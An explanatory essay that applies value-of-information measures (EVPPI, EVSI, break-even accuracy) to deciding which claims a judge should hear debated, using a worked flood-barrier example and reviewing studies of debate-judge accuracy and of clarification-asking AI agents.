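|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | +7 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $200,000 | +2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| $240,000 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| $300,000 | −3 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| $400,000 | −8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| $700,000 | −23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three values peak at a weight of $240,000 a hectare, where the council would be indifferent, and fall on either side. The zeros match the disputes that the switchover points ruled out at each weight, but the table also shows how much the others are worth. At $300,000, settling the flood risk is worth thirteen times as much as settling the barrier's effectiveness. At $700,000, several answers in Alice's favour together could still persuade the town to build. Two councillors who agree on every probability can reasonably want to hear different debates if one values the wetland more.

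### A cancer treatment revisited

Felli and Hazen tested whether the usual sensitivity analyses identify the facts worth learning. They reanalyzed the throat cancer study by Plante and colleagues, in which the best treatment had an expected 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. Using the study's published ranges and comments, they gave most of the uncertain quantities a probability distribution, usually with its peak at the original estimate and 95% of the probability inside the plausible range. Then they simulated the decision many times to estimate the value of learning each quantity, each pair, and all of them together.

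Learning every uncertain quantity was worth 6.066 quality-adjusted weeks, or 5.62% of the 108. Plante and colleagues had judged the decision sensitive to five quantities, including the benefit of combining the treatments, but learning any one of the five was worth less than 1.2% of the 108 weeks, or about nine days. The most valuable single quantity was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which Plante and colleagues had not flagged. It also doesn't appear in any of the one-way or two-way analyses that Felli and Hazen list from the original study. Learning it together with quality of life after radiation was worth 3.29%, and learning it together with the risk of dying in surgery was worth 2.95%.

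The flood barrier shows how a quantity can look important even when settling it is worth almost nothing. Suppose the judge thinks e is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, instead of either 0.7 or 0.9. The tornado bar now runs from −$1 million to +$15 million, and an ordinary sensitivity analysis would flag e because the bar crosses zero. But the chance that e is below its switchover point of 0.625 is only one in sixteen, and the average loss from building in those cases is only $500,000, because the options are almost equally good near the switchover point. EVPPI(e) is therefore about $31,000, less than 1% of the EVPPI for the flood risk.

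Felli and Hazen compared the measures on three published medical decisions in an earlier paper, *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998). They explained that the usual measures can badly overstate sensitivity because the payoff often changes little when the decision changes.

Felli and Hazen inferred the distributions behind the cancer result from another team's ranges, and different distributions would have given different values. They also had to judge what counts as a small gain. They thought that 5.62% seemed significant and weren't sure about 3%, but they left that judgment to the decision-maker. The six-week gain is for one patient, but a finding about radiation could guide the treatment of every later patient with the same cancer. A clinic that expects to treat a thousand of them could multiply the gain by a thousand before comparing it with the cost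 of a trial. The value of debating a claim should likewise be scaled up for the number of decisions that depend on it.

### Whether a true answer can do harm

An EVPPI can be zero but never negative. If the town learns X for free, it can still do what it was going to do anyway, so its best option after any answer is at least as good, given that answer, as its original choice. This must also be true on average over the answers, and the average value of the original choice is its expected value now. Learning X first is therefore at least as good as choosing now, and it is strictly better if there is any chance of an answer that would make another option better than the original choice.

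*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) credits this result to L. J. Savage (1954) and I. J. Good (1967), and philosophers often call it Good's theorem. It applies to someone who learns a proposition for certain and updates on it by the standard rule of conditional probability. Graves extended it to people who only become more or less confident in a proposition, as a judge might after an inconclusive debate.

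The theorem is about averages, so learning a true answer can still lead to a worse result. At $300,000 a hectare, the town does not plan to build. If it learns that Alice is right about the barrier's effectiveness, it will build, because the expected net benefit is now +1. If Bob turns out to be right about the flood risk, the town will have lost an expected $17 million that it would have kept without the answer. Before the debate, though, the town should expect the gains from learning the answer to outweigh the losses. This expectation depends on the town's own probabilities, so the theorem doesn't protect against a judge whose probabilities are badly wrong.

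It also assumes that nobody else reacts to what the decision-maker learns. Suppose that a contractor will sign today at $20 million but would add $15 million to the price if a public debate established that the flood risk was 0.6. The town would then gain $8 million instead of $23 million if Alice is right, and nothing if Bob is right, for an expected gain of $4 million. Signing now has an expected gain of $7 million, so the town would do better to sign without the debate. Free information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off in expectation, but it can do so for someone who has to bargain.

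### Decisions that happen only once

Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano (2024) object in *The value of perfect information for the problem* that the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) can be too high a price for a decision that nobody will repeat. In their example, a company owns land with a one-in-four chance of containing oil. It can sell the land for $90,000, or drill and make $700,000 if there is oil or lose $100,000 if there isn't. Drilling earns $100,000 on average, so the company should drill. With perfect information, it would drill only if there was oil and otherwise sell, earning $242,500 on average. The EVPI is the difference, $142,500.

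They think a manager would be unlikely to pay that much for a report, since drilling costs only $100,000 and also reveals whether there is oil. They propose a lower ceiling, the smallest of the EVPI, the loss the manager wants to avoid, and the best payoff available in the worst case. In this example, the ceiling is $90,000.

A manager who is willing to drill without the report has no reason to find a price of $142,500 absurd. With the report, the company ends up with $557,500 if there is oil and loses $52,500 if there isn't. If it drills without the report, it makes $700,000 or loses $100,000. Both plans average $100,000, and the bad outcome is milder with the report. But a manager might reasonably prefer a certain $90,000 to a gamble that averages $100,000 and usually loses money. The utilities should reflect that aversion to risk by giving less credit to large gains.

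Risk aversion can raise or lower the value of information. Bickel considers an oil company whose well has an average value of $10 million but a 31% chance of losing money. Perfect information about the well is worth $3.96 million if the company is indifferent to risk and $4.90 million if it is moderately risk-averse, because the information also protects it from a gamble it dislikes. But Bickel also cites a proof by Mehrez that when the risky option is no better on average than the safe one, a risk-averse decision-maker will never pay more for perfect information than one who is indifferent to risk. The $4.5 million figure may therefore be too high or too low for a town that a severe flood would ruin.

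### Calculating EVPPI in large models

An EVPPI is easy to calculate by hand when there are three disputes with two possible answers each, but it usually requires simulation when a model has dozens of uncertain quantities, each with a continuous range.

The direct method is nested simulation. In an outer loop, the analyst draws a value for the quantity of interest. In an inner loop, she holds that value fixed, draws values for everything else many times, and averages the results for each option. She records the best average, then repeats the process with a new value. With 1,000 draws in each loop, each quantity of interest takes a million runs of the model, or more than eleven days if each run takes a second.

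Using too few inner draws biases the estimate upwards. The value of learning e in the flood barrier example is zero, but suppose an analyst estimates it with only one inner draw for each value of e. She will treat the result of that draw, which has random values of p and H, as the average for that value of e. Whenever the draw has p = 0.2, she will conclude that the town should not build if e has that value. Her estimate will average 4.5, the EVPI for all three facts. With two inner draws it will average 2.25, and it approaches zero only as the number of inner draws grows. A judge who relied on short simulations would keep assigning value to claims that have none.

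Regression takes less computation. The analyst runs the model once on each of, say, a few thousand random draws of all the quantities together, and records the net benefit of each option. To value one quantity, she plots each option's net benefit against it and fits a smooth curve. The height of the curve at each value estimates the option's average net benefit given that value, so the curve replaces the inner loop. She then takes the height of the highest curve at each draw, averages these heights, and subtracts the highest overall average of any single option. For the flood barrier, the curve would pass near +3 at e = 0.7 and near +11 at e = 0.9. Both are positive, so learning e would not change the decision, and its estimated value is zero.

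Straub and colleagues draw curves of this kind for their three protection systems, plotting 500 simulated cases against each uncertain input. To reduce the noise, they averaged over the random load that a system will face before plotting, and the points lay much closer to the curve than when they simulated the load along with everything else.

With regression, an analyst can use the same set of runs for every quantity, so ranking thirty claims takes thirty curves but only one simulation. However, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the curve fits. Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship could hide a switchover point or produce a false one, and fitting becomes harder when the analyst wants the joint value of many claims.

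## The value of a debate whose verdict may be wrong

EVPPI is the value of learning the truth about a claim, but a debate gives only a verdict, which may be wrong. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from evidence that can mislead. Raiffa and Schlaifer worked it out for statistical samples, and the same calculation applies to a debate if the decision-maker knows how often verdicts are right.

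For each possible verdict v, she works out what she would believe after hearing it and which option would then be best. She averages the expected results of those best options, counting each verdict in proportion to its probability, and subtracts the expected result of choosing now:

EVSI = Σ P(v) × max E(u | v) − max E(u)

Bayes' rule supplies the new beliefs. For a debate between Alice and Bob,

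P(Bob is right | verdict for Bob) = P(verdict for Bob | Bob is right) × P(Bob is right) / P(verdict for Bob)

*Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) applies this to a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it costs $5, a soaking costs $50, and the chance of rain is 0.3. A forecaster predicts rain before 90% of rainy days and dry weather before 80% of dry ones. A forecast of rain raises the chance of rain to 0.66, so she takes the umbrella, and a dry forecast lowers it to 0.05, so she leaves it. These forecasts are worth $1.45 to her, while perfect ones would be worth $3.50. The EVSI never exceeds the EVPPI, and it is never negative because she can ignore a forecast that is too unreliable to act on.

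### Break-even accuracy

In the flood case, the accuracy a of a debate about the flood risk is the probability that the judge rules for the debater who is right. Suppose a is 0.8, the weight on the wetland is back at $100,000 a hectare, and the judge starts at even odds. After a verdict for Alice, the judge's credence in Bob's figure is 0.2, so building is worth 23 − 32 × 0.2 = $16.6 million and the town builds. After a verdict for Bob, the credence is 0.8, so building is worth −$2.6 million and the town does nothing. The two verdicts are equally likely, so the town expects 0.5 × 16.6 + 0.5 × 0 = $8.3 million with the debate. It expects $7 million without it, so the EVSI is $1.3 million.

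A verdict that is wrong one time in five is therefore worth less than a third of the $4.5 million that certainty would be worth. The town was going to build anyway, so only a verdict for Bob can change its choice. If that verdict is right, the town avoids a loss of 9, but if it is wrong, the town gives up a gain of 23. Each debater has an even chance of being right, so

EVSI = 0.5 × a × 9 − 0.5 × (1 − a) × 23 = 16a − 11.5

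This is zero at a = 0.719, the break-even accuracy. If the judge is less accurate than that, a verdict for Bob leaves the judge less than 71.9% sure that Bob is right, and the town should still build. The town would also build after a verdict for Alice, so the debate can't change its choice and has no value.

The two kinds of mistake don't cost the same, so the judge's average accuracy isn't enough to determine what a debate is worth. If the judge is right nine times in ten when Alice is right and two times in three when Bob is, the debate is worth 4.5 × 0.67 − 11.5 × 0.1, or about $1.85 million. If the two accuracies are swapped, it is worth only about $220,000, although the average accuracy is the same.

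The accuracy of verdicts can also change which claim is most worth debating. At $300,000 a hectare, the EVPPI is $6.5 million for the flood risk and $3 million for the wetland. If verdicts are right with probability a, the debates are worth 16a − 9.5 and 9a − 6 million dollars. The flood risk depends on climate projections that a judge might find hard to assess, while an ecologist can show the judge a map of the wetland. If verdicts are right 65% of the time on the flood risk and 90% of the time on the wetland, the first debate is worth $0.9 million and the second $2.1 million, so the wetland is the better claim to debate even though its EVPPI is lower.

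### When a little information is worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984) that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information adds nothing to the value of a decision. As the evidence becomes more reliable, its value is flat at first and rises only later. In the flood case, the value stays at zero as the judge's accuracy increases from 0.5, a coin toss, to 0.719.

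A debate has no value unless its verdict is accurate enough to change the judge's choice. The further the judge's prior belief is from the point of indifference, the more accurate the verdict has to be.

| Credence that Bob is right | Break-even accuracy | EVSI at 0.8 accuracy, $ million | EVPPI(p), $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.30 | 0.86 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
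| 0.719 | 0.50 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

Radner and Stiglitz's result does not hold for a judge who is exactly indifferent. At a credence of 0.719, any verdict decides the judge's choice, so even a debate that is right 51% of the time is worth about $130,000.

If a judge splits a fixed amount of attention across three hurried debates, each could fall below its break-even accuracy and be worth nothing, whereas one careful debate on the flood risk would have been worth over a million dollars.

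### How accurate judges are

In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also from 2024, that debate helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A judge with no time to read the flood records is closer to the judge in the first study.

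Newer results fall on both sides of the 72% accuracy that the flood debate needs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates on controversial factual claims. Language models given human personas were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. In the flood case, a debate before judges with 70.1% accuracy would be worth nothing, while one before judges with 78.5% accuracy would be worth about $1.1 million.

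Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. About half of the human judges began with a false belief. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI expert arguing for one answer did not improve it. That is a real gain for people who started out worse than chance, but 57.6% is far short of 72%. A town that obeyed verdicts this unreliable would be $2.3 million worse off on average than one that ignored them. An EVSI of zero assumes that the town knows how unreliable they are.

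Judges' confidence helps to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In a larger pool of human judges, Carro and colleagues found that 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, but 75% were correct when the judge's confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. If the town acted only on these verdicts, and they were split evenly between the debaters, a confident verdict for Bob would come up about 14% of the time and save an expected $1 million. The debate would then be worth about $140,000, even though verdicts overall fall short of the break-even accuracy. Judges should therefore report a probability as well as a winner.

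Post-debate accuracy also includes what the judge knew beforehand. In the same study, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before the debates and 90.4% afterwards. In the flood case, each percentage point above the break-even accuracy is worth $160,000, so asking a judge like this without a debate would be worth about $2.1 million to the town, and a debate would add about $890,000. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a statistically significant drop.

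A debate can make a judge less accurate if she gives a persuasive argument more weight than it deserves, so its value to a real judge can be negative. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the judge updates correctly on what she hears.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates judges who benefit from those who don't. One model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second model said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. (The score, macro-F1, averages how well a judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so it isn't comparable with the 72%.)

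In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of the cases where its verdict was correct, but with a critic it had done so in only 16% to 31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a town could cheaply test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

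Where debate helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. If that carried over to a debate in which Alice proposes her figure for the flood risk, the judge would be less likely to accept it when it is wrong. That mistake costs the town less than rejecting her figure when it is right. For a judge already above break-even, cutting the rate of wrong acceptances by 10 points is worth $450,000, compared with $1.15 million for an equal cut in the rate of wrong rejections.

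These experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Nobody can look up whether the chance of a severe flood is 0.2 or 0.6, so the town can't measure its judge's accuracy on that dispute. But it can treat the break-even accuracy of 72% as a switchover point and ask whether the judge is plausibly right more often than that on questions like this one.

### The cost of judging and when to stop

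Hearing a debate takes computing power and the judge's time, and it may delay the decision. The net value of a debate is its EVSI minus the cost of hearing it. If hearing a debate about the flood risk costs $500,000, a debate with an accuracy of 0.8 has a net value of $800,000, and the break-even accuracy rises from 0.719 to 0.75.

The resulting rule is to hear the debate with the highest net value, update on the verdict, recalculate the value of every remaining debate, and stop when none has a positive net value. With an accuracy of 0.8, a second debate on the flood risk would be worth nothing after a verdict for Alice, because even a verdict for Bob would only bring the judge back to even odds, at which the town builds. After a verdict for Bob, a second debate would be worth $2.24 million, more than the first, because it could stop the town from abandoning a barrier that might be worth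 $23 million.

The rule can stop too early because it looks only one debate ahead. With an accuracy of 0.7, a single debate on the flood risk is worth nothing, so a judge who followed the rule would never start. But if the first verdict is for Bob, the judge's credence in him rises to 0.7, close to the point of indifference, and a second debate is then worth $2.34 million. Bob has an even chance of winning the first debate, so a plan to hold a second only if he wins is worth $1.17 million. At $500,000 a debate, the plan costs $750,000 on average, which is less than it is worth.

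That calculation holds only if the second judge's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both judges fall for the same argument, the second verdict adds nothing. Carro and colleagues found that human judges who voted in groups reached 62.5% accuracy, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Increasing the number of language model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. When copies of one model discussed the case and had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. This is some evidence that extra verdicts from people are worth collecting, but extra copies of the same model seem to add little.

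Extra rounds within a single debate may also add little value. In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, judges who read only the proposer's answer and the critic's first response reached the same verdict as judges who also read the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. If reading the rebuttals takes any real effort, the judge should usually stop after the first criticism. Very high-stakes decisions might be an exception, because changing one verdict in fifty could justify a lot of extra reading.

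### Agents that decide whether to ask or act

Researchers have already built this kind of rule into AI agents. When someone asks an agent to book a flight to London, the agent can act on its best guess or ask a question first, and each question takes some of the user's time and patience.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model agent estimate the probability of each thing the user might want, simulate the user's answers to several possible questions, and calculate how much each answer would improve its choice. The agent asked the most valuable question if its value exceeded a fixed penalty for asking, and otherwise acted. They tested it on guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, recommending flights, and online shopping. They compared it with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, decided when they were ready to act, or asked until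 their confidence passed a threshold.

In one run, the value-of-information agent asked more questions when the stakes were higher. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, a correct diagnosis earned 10, and each question subtracted 0.05. In the animal game, the agent correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, while an agent that waited for 90% confidence asked seventeen. In the diagnosis task, the confidence-based agent reached 90% after nine questions and gave the wrong answer, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and got it right.

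The results are good but less clear-cut than the paper's summary, according to which the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the combined animal and medical task with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. But an agent that always asked the maximum number of questions, 20 for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis, scored 14.40. When the penalty was 0.05, that agent's score fell to 6.00, while the value-of-information agent scored 9.07.

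With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method won at low question costs but lost at high ones. At 0.20 a question it scored −0.96, worse than an agent that asked nothing. With a correct calculation, it would not have asked. One likely cause is that the model's probabilities were inaccurate, since Dong and colleagues found them poorly calibrated on the medical task. Two of their tables give different scores for this model at 0.05 a question, 5.01 and 4.05, so the exact margins are uncertain.

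*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that also asks only when asking is worth more than acting. On a benchmark of household cooking tasks, in which a simulated user has hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR.

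Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built a version that reduced its uncertainty as much as it could, whether or not that would improve its answer. On ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions, this version averaged 9.1 questions at its most generous setting and scored 0.536 for correctness. REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. The difference in correctness is small, but the fact that REVOIR asked fewer questions supports Howard's argument that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to what is worth learning.

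REVOIR asked fewer questions when the user could correct its answer afterwards, because acting was then another way to learn. Debate would likewise be worth less if the town could start building, learn the true flood risk within a year, and cancel at a total loss of $3 million. Starting now would then have an expected value of $10 million (0.5 × 23 − 0.5 × 3). A perfect debate beforehand would add only $1.5 million, and a debate with an accuracy of 0.8 would add nothing, because the town should start building whatever the verdict.

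An answer can also lose its value if it comes too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and gave it to the agent partway through. On one benchmark, agents that learned the missing goal 10% of the way into a task succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 80% for agents that had it from the start and 40% for agents that never got it. The success rate fell to 50% when agents learned the goal 30% of the way through, and to 39% at 70%. Details about which data to use kept some of their value until about halfway.

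The paper also claims that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but its results on a set of software-repair tasks contradict this. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. How quickly an answer loses its value seems to depend on how much of the work the agent can still change.

In a separate test of 300 sessions in which agents could ask questions whenever they liked, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the task, respectively, which is far too late to correct a misunderstood goal.

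The flood barrier has the same problem with timing. Once the town has spent half of the $20 million, finishing the barrier costs only $10 million more and has a net value of 16 − 10 − 5 = $1 million, even if Bob is right about the flood risk. A debate about that risk is then worth nothing, although it was worth up to $4.5 million before construction.

### What carries over to debate

A debate judge could use the same rule as these agents, comparing the gain from one more answer with the cost of getting it, but would inherit the rule's weaknesses. Dong's agent and REVOIR both estimate the value of one question at a time, so they can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together, just as the judge with an accuracy of 0.7 missed the second debate. Both also depend on a language model's probabilities, which were good enough for guessing animals but worse for diagnosing patients.

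The biggest difference from a debate is that the simulated users who answer the agents' questions in both studies know the answer and give it truthfully, while Alice and Bob each want to win. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested users who gave useless replies, such as "Just go with your best guess", a fifth of the time, and REVOIR held up well. But those users were careless, and a careless answer doesn't push the agent towards a particular mistake, as a debater's answer can.

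Most of the questions were also about what the user wanted, which the user knows better than anyone. They were more like asking the council how much it values a hectare of wetland than asking how likely a flood is. Neither Alice nor Bob knows the true flood risk, so the judge could end up with the wrong figure even if both are honest.

An agent can estimate the value of a question by simulating the user's reply. To do the same for a debate, the judge would have to predict how reliable the verdict will be before hearing any arguments. Experiments with judges offer only a rough guide, since accuracy after a debate ranged from 47.5% to 96% within a single study, depending on the judge.

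## Several claims at once

Except for the EVPI, which covers every disputed fact, each value so far is for debating one claim on its own. A judge with time for two or three debates can make a serious mistake by adding these values together, or by dropping every claim whose value is zero.

### Claims that overlap

At $300,000 a hectare, settling the flood risk is worth $6.5 million, settling the wetland $3 million, and settling the barrier's effectiveness $0.5 million. Those add up to $10 million. The net benefit of building in each of the eight possible states, in millions of dollars, is

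| | e = 0.7, H = 20 | e = 0.7, H = 80 | e = 0.9, H = 20 | e = 0.9, H = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | −12 | −30 | −8 | −26 |
| p = 0.6 | +16 | −2 | +28 | +10 |

If the town knew which of the eight states it was in, it would build in three of them and expect a gain of (16 + 28 + 10) / 8 = 6.75 million dollars. Without the information it doesn't build and gets zero, so the EVPI is $6.75 million. The sum of the three EVPPIs, $10 million, is too high because it counts some gains more than once. The state in which Alice is right about everything raises all three EVPPIs, but the town can build the barrier only once.

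Once the judge knows the flood risk, settling the other two disputes adds little. If Bob is right about the risk, every figure in the top row is negative, so the town doesn't build whatever e and H are. If Alice is right, building is worth 13 on average, and knowing e and H would only help the town avoid the −2 outcome, which has a one in four chance. That is worth 0.5, or 0.25 after averaging over whether Alice or Bob is right. Before the judge knew the flood risk, knowing both e and H was worth 3.

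Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call two pieces of information substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable. In their simplest example, someone earns a point for correctly guessing a random bit and can see two exact copies of it. Seeing either copy is worth half a point, and seeing the second as well adds nothing. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are milder substitutes for a commuter wondering whether it will rain.

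Overlap of this kind is common. According to *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis* (Samson, Wirth and Rickard, 1989), the values of perfect information are additive only under certain conditions, and in a large proportion of decision problems they are far from additive.

### Claims that matter only together

In Chen and Waggoner's example of complements, the answer is again a bit, but the two signals are independent random bits, and the answer is 1 exactly when they differ. A guesser who sees only one signal still has even odds, while one who sees both knows the answer.

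The flood barrier has a pair like this at $140,000 a hectare. Suppose that the climate projections are beyond the judge, so nobody can debate the flood risk and it stays at its average of 0.4. Building is then worth

| | H = 20 | H = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.7 | +5.2 | −3.2 |
| e = 0.9 | +13.2 | +4.8 |

Building is worth $5 million on average, so the town plans to build. It would still be worth $1 million if the judge learned only that Bob is right about the barrier's effectiveness, and $0.8 million if the judge learned only that he is right about the wetland. Neither finding alone would stop the town, so each claim has an EVPPI of zero. But there is a one in four chance that Bob is right about both, and knowing that would save the town $3.2 million. Resolving both claims is therefore worth $800,000, and a judge who dropped claims with an EVPPI of zero one at a time would lose all of that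 value.

If learning whether one claim is true has no value by itself, learning it cannot make another claim less valuable. Knowing both is worth at least as much as knowing only the second, and the first adds nothing by itself, so the second must be worth at least as much after the first is known as it was alone. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves a version of this, that one source can reduce the value of another only if some answer from it would change the decision. In the paper's example, with three options and three possible states, a source that cannot change the choice raises the value of another by a quarter, because it nearly rules out one state and leaves doubt that the other source can resolve. With different starting beliefs, the same two sources are worth 2.5 each, but after hearing one, the other is worth less than 0.1.

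So a zero EVPPI doesn't show that a claim is redundant, since a claim is redundant when resolving another claim already provides its value. An analyst also can't permanently label a pair of claims as substitutes or complements. The barrier's effectiveness and the wetland are complements at $140,000 a hectare. At $300,000 they are substitutes, because they are worth 0.5 and 3 separately but only 3 together, less than the sum of their separate values. Chen and Waggoner looked for non-trivial signals that would be substitutes in every decision problem, and their results were mostly negative.

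Information that will arrive later can also act as a complement. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) argues that people who know they will receive free information later may have reason to buy a small amount now that would otherwise never be worth buying. If the state's ecologists will publish their wetland count before the council votes, a debate about the barrier's effectiveness could be worth up to $800,000 instead of nothing.

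### Dropping a group of claims safely

The judge therefore has to value the dropped claims as a group, taking into account what the debates will reveal. If S is the set of claims the judge will debate and D is the set to drop, then

loss from dropping D = EVPPI(S and D together) − EVPPI(S)

If S and D cover all the uncertain facts, the first term is the EVPI. Dropping D is safe if the loss is negligible compared with the cost of debating the claims in D.

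| Value of a hectare | Debated | Dropped | Value of what is debated | Loss from dropping the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | p | e, H | 4.5 | 0 |
| $140,000 | p | e, H | 5.5 | 0 |
| $300,000 | p | e, H | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| $300,000 | e, H | p | 3 | 3.75 |

The second row uses the weight at which the claims about the barrier's effectiveness and the wetland were together worth $800,000. If the judge can debate the flood risk after all, the pair is worth nothing, so the judge can safely drop it.

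Those zeros depend on the debate about the flood risk always reaching the truth. Suppose instead that verdicts are right 80% of the time and a hectare is worth $100,000. After a verdict for Bob, the town abandons the barrier, because building it is worth −2.6 on average. But one time in four, the judge would learn that Alice was right about both of the other disputes, and building would be worth +3.2. Learning the truth about both disputes is therefore worth $800,000 after a verdict for Bob and nothing after a verdict for Alice, or $400,000 on average. The judge might lose more by dropping claims when verdicts on the remaining claims are less reliable.

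How well the rule works also depends on the list of claims. In the throat cancer decision that Felli and Hazen reanalyzed, a judge who kept the best pair of quantities and dropped the rest because each looked small would have given up more than two-fifths of the value of learning them all.

### Claims inside other claims

In a recursive debate, most claims are subclaims, which affect the choice only by supporting the claim above them. Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, prove that if Y tells the decision-maker nothing more about the outcome once she knows X, then learning Y cannot be worth more than learning X. So in a chain of claims, the value of learning each claim stays the same or falls with distance from the decision.

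The reasoning goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments by asking whether one was a garbled version of another. Suppose the town knows the true flood risk but not whether storms have become more frequent. It could draw an answer at random, using the probability that storms have become more frequent given that flood risk. The random answer would be related to the flood risk exactly as the true answer is. Since storms matter to the choice only through the flood risk, acting on the random answer would do as well on average as acting on the true one. A town that knows the flood risk can therefore always do at least as well on average as a town that knows only about the storms.

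As a two-level example, suppose that Alice's figure of 0.6 is right if both heavy storms have become more frequent and the reservoir upstream can no longer hold back their water. Otherwise, Bob's 0.2 is right. The judge gives the storm claim a probability of 0.625 and the reservoir claim 0.8, and treats them as independent, so the chance that Alice is right is still 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5.

At $100,000 a hectare, the town plans to build. If the storm claim is false, Bob is right and the town saves 9 by not building. If the claim is true, the town builds as planned. Settling the storm claim is therefore worth 0.375 × 9 = 3.375. In the same way, settling the reservoir claim is worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The table repeats the calculation at $300,000 a hectare, where the town won't build unless it finds a reason to.

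| Settled for certain | $100,000 a hectare | $300,000 a hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Storm claim only | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Reservoir claim only | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Both, which settles the flood risk | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Neither subclaim is worth more than the flood risk at either weight. At the lower weight the two are substitutes, and their separate values add up to more than 4.5. One false subclaim is enough to stop a town that plans to build, and the other then doesn't matter. At the higher weight they are complements, and their separate values add up to less than 6.5. A town that plans not to build should change its mind only if both subclaims are true, so confirming one makes the other more valuable.

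This case also counts against a rule of thumb that Shah and colleagues draw from their example. They suggest that sources compete when they bear on the choice between the same two options and help each other when they bear on different pairs, though they say they have no precise criterion. The town has only two options, and at $300,000 a hectare either subclaim alone can change its choice, yet the subclaims help each other.

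Poh and Horvitz's limit applies only to knowing a claim for certain, so a debate about a subclaim can be worth more than a debate about its parent. At $100,000 a hectare, a debate on the flood risk with an accuracy of 0.8 is worth $1.3 million. If the storm claim depends on rainfall records that a judge can read with an accuracy of 0.95, a debate on it is worth about $2.7 million. Recursion is worthwhile when the town gains more from the judge's higher accuracy on the subclaim than it loses by learning about something further from the decision.

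The limit is most useful for ruling out claims. If settling a claim isn't worth a debate, neither is settling any one of its subclaims. Poh and Horvitz prove the same result for groups, so the judge can apply the joint-value rule at the top of the tree and drop whole branches without examining the claims in them. The judge can often get the ranking from a diagram of which facts depend on which, without any numbers.

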